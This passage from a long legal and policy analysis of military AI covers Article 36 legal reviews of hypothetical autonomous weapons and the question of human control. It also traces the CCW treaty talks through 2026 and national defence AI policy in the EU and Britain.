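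That reasoning holds only if the officer can make an independent check. If the officer's control is only nominal, reviewing the bomb alone would miss the most likely cause of an unlawful strike.

The case for review also has a weakness, because almost anything can inform an attack. Buchan excludes terrain mapping and navigation software, but people who plan strikes use maps too. A narrower test would be whether the software singles out particular people or objects for attack. This would cover System B but not maps or weather forecasts.

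A defence ministry can also avoid the argument by ordering a review of System B as policy, without conceding that Article 36 requires one. American weapons reviews already rest on policy, so a review on this basis need not be weak. The reviewer could examine how often the software is wrong about each kind of target, whether the screen shows how old the information is, and how many proposals one officer can properly check. However, a ministry can waive its own policy when it is in a hurry. The ministry also needs to specify that the review is a legal one. The Pentagon's senior review of certain autonomous weapons, for example, is a policy check in addition to the legal review.

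### Who conducts the review, and when

Suppose System A's owner has joined the protocol. Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review. When Lawand compared the published procedures, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the task to a senior legal officer who consulted experts. Sweden's committee included weapons researchers and a foreign ministry lawyer. In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct the reviews, according to the ministry's *UK weapon reviews*. The ministry has since reorganised the centre, first as Defence Futures.

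The law permits even a commander in the field to conduct a review with a legal adviser's help. Buchan doubts this would work for complex AI, because neither the commander nor the adviser is likely to understand the training data or to have anyone nearby who does.

Lawand advises starting the legal review at the concept stage, reviewing again as prototypes and test results arrive, and finishing before anyone signs a production or purchase contract. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point in a weapons project. Involving lawyers early matters particularly for the human role. If the reviewer of System A wants an abort link, engineers can add one to a drawing far more easily than to 2,000 finished munitions.

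### From description to legal test

The reviewer begins with what the weapon is and how the force expects to use it. Lawand's list includes the technical design, the intended targets and the way the weapon causes damage. The reviewer has to assess normal or expected use but does not have to consider every possible misuse. A project team could therefore get an easy approval by describing System A as a desert weapon when the army's war plans put it in farmland with villages, so a careful reviewer would ask to see the plans.

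Reviewers next check for bans and restrictions on specific weapons. Treaties or customary law prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind, among others, and restrict mines and incendiary weapons. System A has an ordinary explosive warhead, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so it should pass this step. A variant that saved its battery by landing beside a road and waiting for a vehicle might count as a mine, in which case the rules on mines would apply. Britain and Norway also consider law likely to bind them soon, which can keep them from buying a weapon they would later have to scrap.

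If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. Article 35 prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and those expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Article 51 prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A shell carrying a contagious disease would fail this last test wherever it was fired. System A can be directed at tanks in an empty desert, and its explosion ends within a second.

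Lawand says reviewers should also consider the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Buchan regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, not as a test of whether a weapon is lawful.

This is a low bar, because a weapon passes if it can be used lawfully somewhere. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explains that traditional reviews normally leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. That makes sense for a rifle, but System A's software carries out part of the distinction after the commander has made the last decision.

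Copeland therefore proposes an extra "functional review" of any software function governed by the targeting rules. The reviewer identifies those rules, decides what standard of compliance the function must meet, and tests its performance in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer also determines how much human control the system needs to be lawful and confirms who is responsible for what. Australia added this step to its guide and planned in March 2024 to trial it over the next 12 to 24 months. Including a functional review seems the better approach for System A, because a review that did not test how the classifier performs near a village would miss the main legal risk.

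### Reading the test evidence

Lawand lists accuracy, failure rates, the area a weapon covers and the ability to limit its effects in time and space. For System A, the key figure is how often the classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, since even a low rate can produce many false matches where tanks are few. The reviewer needs to know how the testers measured that rate.

If testers showed the classifier 50 civilian vehicles and it misidentified one, the measured error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.1% to nearly 11%. If it misidentified 20 out of 1,000, the rate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The narrower interval assumes 1,000 different vehicles, and a thousand pictures of the same ten lorries would provide much weaker evidence.

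An average error rate can also hide the conditions in which a weapon fails. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 vehicles appeared in clear weather, with 8 mistakes, and 200 in rain, with 12. The error rate is then 1% in clear weather and 6% in rain. A reviewer who sees only the overall 2% might approve launches in both. Buchan gives a similar example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much worse at high speed in bad weather. A reviewer of such a weapon can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works.

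### Conditions that set the human role

Besides approving or rejecting a weapon outright, a reviewer can approve it with restrictions or require design changes first, because Article 36 covers use that would be unlawful in only some circumstances. Swedish rules provide for both, and Australian reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations. If developers cannot show that an AI system is predictable enough, Buchan suggests confining it to defence or to stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout its use.

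For System A, the conditions might read as follows:

1. The munition may attack only the three models of tank in the test set.
2. The search area must be outside towns and villages and no larger than 5 km by 5 km. The software must keep the munition inside it.
3. A search may last 30 minutes, or 10 if a public road crosses the area. The munition must then disarm itself and come down at a point the operator chose before launch.
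4. Nobody may launch it at night or in rain, fog or snow.
5. A battalion commander or someone more senior must approve each launch after viewing images of the whole area that are less than ten minutes old, and must record how many civilians and civilian vehicles they show.
6. If the images show any, nobody may launch a munition that lacks a video link and an abort control. With these fitted, an operator must watch the whole flight, and the munition must break off if the link fails.
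7. Operators and approving commanders must first complete training that covers the tests the classifier failed.
8. This approval covers software version 1.4 only. Units must report any strike on something other than a tank within 48 hours and stop launching until the reviewer replies.

The fifth condition gives a named person a decision to make and some evidence to base it on. The sixth changes the human role according to who is in the area. In an empty desert, people exercise all their control before launch, while near civilians an operator has to be on the loop, able to abort a strike. Even if the owner has no general policy requiring such an operator, the review would require one for this weapon in this setting.

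A condition is useful only if someone can check whether a unit obeyed it. "Use with due care" adds nothing because the law already requires care. Lawand recommends putting restrictions into the weapon's rules of engagement or operating procedures, since an operator is unlikely to read the legal file. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) describe limits that rules of engagement could include: a fixed area, a time after which a person must check in, human confirmation before a lethal strike, or approval from a higher level when nobody will supervise the system.

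A launch that meets all eight conditions can still be unlawful. The commander also has to judge whether attacking that particular tank at that time is worth the expected harm.

### When a change requires a new review

Buchan would require a new review after any "material change" to a weapon. In his examples, modifying defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks counts as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), which Buchan quotes, sets a lower threshold, under which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Lawand also lists new treaty obligations and new evidence about a weapon's performance as reasons for a new review, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

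| Change | New review of System A? |
|---|---|
| A lighter casing, with the same range and search time | No |
| A battery that extends the search to 45 minutes | Yes, because more traffic can enter the area |
| A classifier retrained on new images | Yes, at least of the test results |
| A move from farmland to snow-covered mountains | Yes, because the tests did not cover snow |
| "Military lorries" added to the target list | Yes |
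| Reports of three strikes on tractors | Yes |
| The state joins a treaty restricting autonomous weapons | Yes |

Retraining is the hardest of these because the munition looks the same and has the same purpose as before. Engineers who teach the classifier to recognise a new tank may also make it worse at recognising a combine harvester. If they retrain it every two weeks and a full review takes three months, they will have produced about six more versions by the time the reviewer approves one.

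Australia extends the review across the weapon's life, with a last stage that monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require continuous review. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears to, because a reviewer can set a retest in advance. Each new version would have to classify the original 1,000 vehicles and some that the engineers have never seen, and it would go back for full review if its results fell outside agreed limits. The unseen vehicles matter because engineers can tune software, even unintentionally, to pass a test they know.

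A legal review cannot rely on earlier tests of software that keeps learning during missions, because the version in the air may be one that nobody has tested. The reviewer could require the engineers to switch learning off before launch and test any changes they want to make afterwards.

### Where reviews go wrong

Even a large and well-designed test may not resemble the battlefield. Tanks on a test range are usually intact, in plain view and of known models, while those at the front may be burnt out, under netting or covered in improvised armour. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network classifies an object as it does, so Buchan warns that good test results may be mostly luck. An enemy can exploit this, and Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Reviewers can ask for tests in which a team tries to fool the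 classifier, but that team will not anticipate everything the enemy does.

A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own legal review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. Britain reviews even equipment already in service with another country's forces. The reviewer needs the supplier's data, but a company may regard its training data and failure rates as trade secrets, and the buyer has little leverage after signing the contract. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest writing transparency and testing requirements into calls for tender. According to Australian Defence Magazine, Australia's "Lawful by Design" initiative will have companies show in their tenders how they have identified and reduced legal risks. If a supplier never provides the data, the reviewer should treat the performance in question as unproven. For example, a system with no test results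 for rain would not be approved for launches in rain.

States often classify their reviews, which makes it hard for anyone outside the ministry to tell whether a review was thorough. Sometimes they have good reason, since a list of the circumstances in which System A fails would be useful to an enemy. The protocol obliges parties to share their procedures with one another, but not their findings. Lawand reported, however, that most American reviews were unclassified and open to requests under freedom-of-information law. A ministry could publish the conditions it attached to the weapon's use and withhold the error rates, though even the conditions might show an enemy when the weapon would not be used.

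The reviewers also usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Lawand accepts this arrangement if the reviewers can be impartial, and considers it hard to justify buying a weapon they have not approved. Outsiders have few ways to check whether reviewers are impartial or whether ministries buy weapons without their approval. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, reported that civil society organisations and a few states questioned whether improving national reviews was the best way to deal with autonomous weapons.

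## Whether states must keep human control: the legal argument and the treaty talks

Many critics of national reviews want a treaty that requires human control, and their opponents reply that existing law is enough. Some lawyers argue that existing law already requires human control, although no IHL treaty contains a general rule of that kind. They infer it from the duties in attack:

1. These duties fall on people.
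2. Carrying them out takes judgment about particular circumstances.
3. People cannot delegate that judgment to a machine.
4. People must therefore keep enough control over each attack to exercise it.

The rival view is that the law regulates people's actions and their results, but leaves people free to choose their tools. On that view, a force that tests System A thoroughly and launches it only where it works well has complied with the law, whether or not anyone can control it after launch.

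### Who carries the duties

Both sides of this debate accept that the legal duties fall on people, but they draw different conclusions. The ICRC concludes that a person has to be in a position to make the legal judgments about an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense reasons in its Law of War Manual that, because the duties bind people and not weapons, a weapon need not be able to make legal judgments itself, but the commander has to use it lawfully, as with a rifle.

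The American reasoning seems right but incomplete. It also leaves System A's commander with the whole duty, even for a tank nobody had seen at launch.

### How particular the judgment has to be

Applying distinction and proportionality seems to require judgment, because both rules depend on facts that can change by the hour. But an artillery battery shelling a trench line assesses the line as a whole rather than each soldier in it, and few lawyers would call the attack unlawful for that reason. One judgment can therefore cover a group of targets, an area and a period of time.

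That judgment can go out of date. A captain on the open sea who concludes that anything approaching at 300 metres per second is a missile may be right all day, while a commander who concludes that a market square holds only enemy vehicles may be right for only two minutes. A reasonable version of the premise is that the commander must have good reason to expect that the relevant facts will still hold when the weapon strikes.

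Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that they could reduce harm to civilians. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a 2018 US white paper arguing that automated targeting functions could let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Suppose tests showed that System A hit half as many civilian vehicles as trained crews did. Requiring a person to confirm each strike might then lead to more deaths, and the duty to choose means that reduce civilian harm would count in the munition's favour.

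However, good results are not enough to satisfy the law. A commander who shells a village without checking who is there, and by luck kills only soldiers, has still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The rival view is therefore wrong in its crude form, which considers only the number of dead civilians. A more careful form is still tenable, because testing a classifier, scouting the target area and deciding not to launch are all steps people take to comply.

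### What people may leave to a machine

Both sides agree that people cannot delegate a judgment to software if "delegate" means handing over responsibility for it. Another objection is that software would judge badly, but that may change. System A's classifier cannot estimate what a tank is worth to tomorrow's operation, though a later system might. The legal argument therefore depends on a stronger claim, that the law reserves the judgment to people even if software would judge better.

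Article 57 gives this claim some support, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s presumably had people in mind. But people have always used instruments to carry out their decisions. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), an American statement to the treaty talks in Geneva, proposed clarifying the law by working through typical uses of autonomous functions. Its first example was a function that more accurately carries out an operator's intent to strike a specific target. Hardly anyone would call that delegating a legal judgment, but System A goes further because it selects the target.

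Whether selecting a target involves legal judgment depends on the munition's instructions. If a commander has already concluded that every tank in an area will be a lawful target for the next 30 minutes, a munition instructed to strike any tank there only has to recognise a tank, and the case against delegation is weak. The case is strong if the munition is instead instructed to strike any vehicle the enemy is using unless the civilian harm would be excessive, because it then has to determine whether the attack is lawful.

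### How much control is enough

If the commander has to judge the attack, someone must be able to anticipate what the weapon will do and keep its effects within what the commander judged. That rules out a munition whose behaviour nobody can predict, but it does not obviously require an abort button. In 1907, a Hague convention banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. States dealt with the loss of control by limiting how long the mines stayed dangerous, and System A's 30-minute limit works the same way.

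The argument therefore gives good support for a minimum of human control, which people may exercise before launch, but much less for any particular form of control, such as approving each target.

Russia opposes a treaty, but its position has something in common with this. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's delegate calling human control important for complying with IHL. Russia wants each state to decide what form that control takes, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At the same meeting, the United States welcomed states' agreement on why compliance requires control and human judgment. Britain has long held that existing IHL is a robust framework for these weapons, although its policy opposes weapons without context-appropriate human involvement.

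Austria, one of the states that want a treaty, said humans must always remain in control. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

Austria argues that a treaty is needed even if the law already requires human control, because states would otherwise interpret the law in a "myriad" of ways and so undermine it. The ICRC also wants rules that the legal argument for human control cannot establish, notably a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

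### From guiding principles to an agreed text

States have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon, which binds only the states that join it. In 1995, for example, they adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus.

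In 2019, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under these, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use is lawful. The group did not specify how much interaction is needed or at what stage. Some states wanted to move faster, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 14 sponsors of a draft protocol, most of them Latin American.

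In November 2023, the parties instead asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years, working mostly on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States were to secure this through measures including "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The group adopted its final report in September 2026, after late changes weakened the draft.

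| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and scale | Included | Included |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself | Stopping or neutralising it where feasible |
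| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use banned | No separate ban |
| Software that changes its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Left out |
| Modified weapons | New review after significant changes | Left out |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Left out |

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes the report's contents and the missing ban, which the ICRC had pointed out. At the preparatory meeting, France said rules on software and modified weapons were missing, and Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating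 a treaty.

The general standard changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which may matter. Only the judgment is clearly human in the new wording, so a state could argue that software that keeps a munition inside its box provides the control. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, presented the new text as lowering the threshold for human control, but France reads the report as reaffirming that humans exercise control over these systems. Italy noted that people may exercise both judgment and control indirectly.

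Even the weaker wording could help the legal argument, because lawyers might cite a text that states accepted by consensus as evidence of what existing law requires. Türkiye tried to prevent this. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said for the record that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control. Other states may not share that reading, but Türkiye's statement makes the report weak evidence of a common legal view.

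The report also describes the systems that later rules might cover. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) quotes its description of such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific targets and the timing.

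According to the chair, they can also choose a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, but choosing a class of objects from which the system picks is not enough. System A therefore fits the description, because it strikes any tank in its box. It is less clear whether it still fits if its commander sends it against five particular tanks that a drone has just filmed. The commander has chosen the targets, but the chair also said that the description depends on what a system can do.

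Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL:Talk! commentary, also warns that networked software might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to the weapon's targeting. If the army linked System B to munitions like System A, this reading could bring System B under the new rules and strengthen the case for a legal review of it.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, 42 states had asked for them, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70. Jurist reports that during the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This last count is not quite comparable with the earlier ones because being open to negotiations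 is a weaker commitment than asking for them.

The proposals for the group's next mandate differed on what the group should produce, by when, and how fast it should work. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee responsible, proposed a compromise (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
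|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

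The United States argued in its working paper that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

Under the adopted mandate, the group will work by consensus to draw up an instrument that specifies how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the final document, the group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements from September. The group's first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027.

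The 2028 deadline is for a report, not for rules, although The Express Tribune's headline *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) might suggest otherwise. If the group recommends a protocol, the parties will still have to adopt it by consensus, and it would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it. The owner of System A can therefore expect no new obligation from these talks before 2029, and perhaps none at all.

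### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result, partly because the decisive talks took place behind closed doors. The final document names no objectors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs the last night from a treaty supporter's perspective. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". At about 2 a.m., after the treaty's supporters had made several concessions, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

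Politico reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and The Express Tribune also names Israel.

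These accounts are compatible if Russia was the state that refused to "negotiate", while a larger number of states opposed binding rules. Several of those states had already stated their position. The United States favoured a non-binding text in its working paper. Türkiye said in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, and Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones. The evidence is weaker for Britain and South Korea, which both called in September for an outcome that all sides could accept. That fits the diplomats' account but does not confirm it.

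Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single state can block a decision. Russia also objected to the agenda, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so without the objectors, as other states did when they agreed treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would also not cover many of the forces most likely to use these weapons. Such a treaty would still bind its members, possibly including System A's owner, and Russia could not veto it.

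### Commitments that do not bind in law

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions. These resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, which he published in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The 2025 resolution urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2026 text in committee.

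States have made other commitments at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the United States launched its own political declaration in 2023.

| Commitment | What it asks of people | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly committee vote, October 2026 | CCW parties should move to negotiations | 163 states in favour; the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against; 9 abstained, including China |
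| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses; trained staff should take appropriate care and be able to deactivate systems that misbehave | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, but not China or Russia |
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | People remain responsible and accountable for decisions | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
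| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including judgment and control over the use of force | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states present, but neither the United States nor China |

The political declaration and the summit texts cover military AI in general, so they apply to System B and, in principle, to System C. In December 2024, the General Assembly also affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. This broad coverage could matter more for System B than the CCW talks, which concern weapons that act without an operator's intervention.

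These texts give a ministry little help in deciding how much human involvement System B needs. "Appropriate" care and involvement could mean six minutes per target or an hour. No outside body checks whether states that endorsed the texts follow them. The specific measures are more useful. For example, a state that endorsed the 2023 declaration should be able to explain how anyone could deactivate System A if it began striking the wrong vehicles. If the munition has no radio link, the state may only be able to answer that it disarms itself after 30 minutes.

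### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments have made more specific promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in making a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

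The states that endorsed the Seoul summit's text also supported human control of nuclear decisions. The United States included a sentence supporting such control in the February 2023 version of its political declaration, but removed the sentence before other states endorsed the final text that November.

The American promise of 2022 covers more than the Biden–Xi statement because it also applies to "informing" a decision, which includes the warnings that reach the president. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data and warns of 200 incoming missiles, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The state still complies with the Biden–Xi statement because a human makes the decision. But if nobody has time to check the warning, the president's control may be only nominal.

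The 2022 wording would also require a person in the warning chain, but does not specify whether that person must check the radar data or may simply pass the report on. Other governments could not easily find out which the person does, because nuclear states keep the details of their command systems secret.

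## How national AI policy becomes defence AI policy

States' commitments to one another leave most decisions about the human role to each government. Many governments have a national AI policy covering hospitals, businesses and government departments, and some have a separate policy for defence. Boardman and McNeish write that defence policies "will be derived" from national ones, but they were describing a system's lifecycle, not surveying actual policies, so the claim needs checking.

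In Britain, national AI policy only partly predicts defence AI policy. Someone who had read the government's general policy could predict the defence ministry's definition of AI, much of the money and urgency behind its work, and, in part, its ethical principles. The general policy is a poor guide to the human role in weapons, which British officials had begun to work out before the national strategy existed.

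### Four ways the two policies connect

A government can use its national AI policy to exempt defence, supply principles that the defence ministry adapts, tell the ministry to write its own policy, or fund and speed up AI adoption.

An exemption leaves the armed forces under whatever law already applied to them. Shared principles, such as human responsibility for what AI does, can carry over into defence, but someone still has to decide what they mean for an officer approving targets. Telling the ministry to write a policy gives it that decision but leaves the content open. Funding and deadlines also affect human involvement, even though they set no rules on it. A ministry that has to field System B within a year has less time to find out how many proposals one officer can properly check.

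Exemption or near-silence seems to be the most common of these. According to the *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, most national policies exclude security and defence or barely mention them, and only a handful have a section on the subject. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published the guidelines in October 2024 to help states write an AI strategy specifically for security and defence.

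The guidelines list 19 steps for developing and adopting such a strategy. Eight are assessments, covering international politics, domestic politics, wider AI policy, international law, ethics, technical standards, the risks of AI and other security risks. National AI policy is therefore one of several inputs, which seems closer to what ministries do than "derived" suggests. UNIDIR also wants each state to set up separate mechanisms for oversight, verification and review, to decide whether to publish the strategy, and to expect to revise it. The guidelines do not prescribe a standard for human involvement, so a ministry could follow every step and still choose a weak one.

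### The European Union's exemption and what remains in force

The clearest exemption is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The preamble gives two reasons: national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

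The EU AI Act exempts only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same recruitment software to armies and supermarkets has to comply with it. The Act can also apply when border police borrow an army's surveillance software.

The exemption removes rules that would have suited System B rather well. The Act requires the makers of a high-risk civilian system to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. If System B ranked job applicants instead of targets, its makers would have to meet these requirements.

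International and national law still binds the armed forces of EU members. All 27 members have joined Additional Protocol I, which sets rules on attacks and requires states to review new weapons. Each member's constitution and statutes also apply to its forces. The European Convention on Human Rights can also apply to their forces abroad, although lawyers dispute how far it covers active combat.

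The EU also bars the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt. The rule binds applicants to the fund, so a member state could still develop such a weapon with its own money. It is unclear whether System A's strikes count as strikes "against humans", since it looks for tanks, most of which have crews.

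### Britain's national strategy and its defence strategy

Britain shows the other three connections. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to invest in AI, spread its benefits across the economy and govern it. The strategy left military use largely to the Ministry of Defence, which was to publish its approach to adopting AI. The ministry did so nine months later, in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a shorter policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

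Some of the content of defence AI policy came from national policy. A ministerial statement in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, presented the defence strategy as supporting the government's aim of making Britain a "science and technology superpower by 2030". The ministry's later rulebook adopts the national strategy's position that no single definition of AI suits every use, and follows the government's general code for buying technology.

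Civilian government helped to shape the ethical principles, but the 2021 national strategy cannot have been their source. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a civilian government body later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, developed them with the ministry and described the work in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over more than 18 months, so the work must have begun by about the end of 2020, well before the strategy came out.

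The ministry's position on weapons draws even less on national AI policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry disclosed that its AI ethics panel had taken no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The policy's default approach, in which people and machines work as a team, comes from a 2018 defence concept note. In 2020, Britain submitted an expert paper on the human role to the CCW talks, with a diagram, reproduced by Boardman and McNeish, of the points in a weapon's life at which people can exercise control. British arms-control diplomacy therefore included the idea of human involvement across the lifecycle a year before the national strategy.

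### From a policy phrase to a project file

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry gave two examples of such involvement, a person supervising the weapon in real time and people controlling it through limits they set beforehand. System A's search box and time limit could therefore count as human involvement if they suit the place where the commander uses the system.

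The UK Ministry of Defence's instructions for project teams are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the first part of which it released publicly in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. JSP 936 covers all military AI, from human resources software to weapons, so it extends the idea of context-appropriate human involvement well beyond weapons. It also connects this idea to "meaningful human control", which governments often treat as a rival term. The ministry says people exercise such control through context-appropriate human involvement. This helps with a weakness in the word "involvement", because a person who is present but cannot influence the result would not satisfy the policy.

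For every agreed use, a team must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the use changes, the team has to look at this again. It must also analyse how functions are divided between people and software in every mode of operation, and show that people remain in control of the system's effects. An ethical risk assessment at the outset gives the project a rating, which determines who has to approve it:

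| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which can delegate the decision |

Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper ethical checks. Every year, its board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

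Anyone on this approval route can presumably withhold approval, and so can the legal reviewer if System A or B goes through a weapons review. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* also lets the duty holder, the person an organisation designates to manage activities that could endanger life, refuse a system. Duty holders should not accept one unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. If a system moves from development into use, the senior officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. Once it is in use, the ministry must halt it if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but the published part of JSP 936 does not specify who gives that order.

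### System B under the British rules

Suppose Britain owns System B. The dispute over whether Article 36 requires a legal review of decision-support software matters less here, because JSP 936 explicitly covers such software. The ministry uses "must" for what teams are required to do and "should" for recommended good practice.

| What JSP 936 asks for | Status | What it means for System B |
|---|---|---|
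| State where people are involved and who is accountable | Must | Name the officer who approves targets, the person who sets the pace and the people responsible for the data |
| Analyse the division of work between people and software | Must | Show that an officer can stay in control at 120 proposals a shift |
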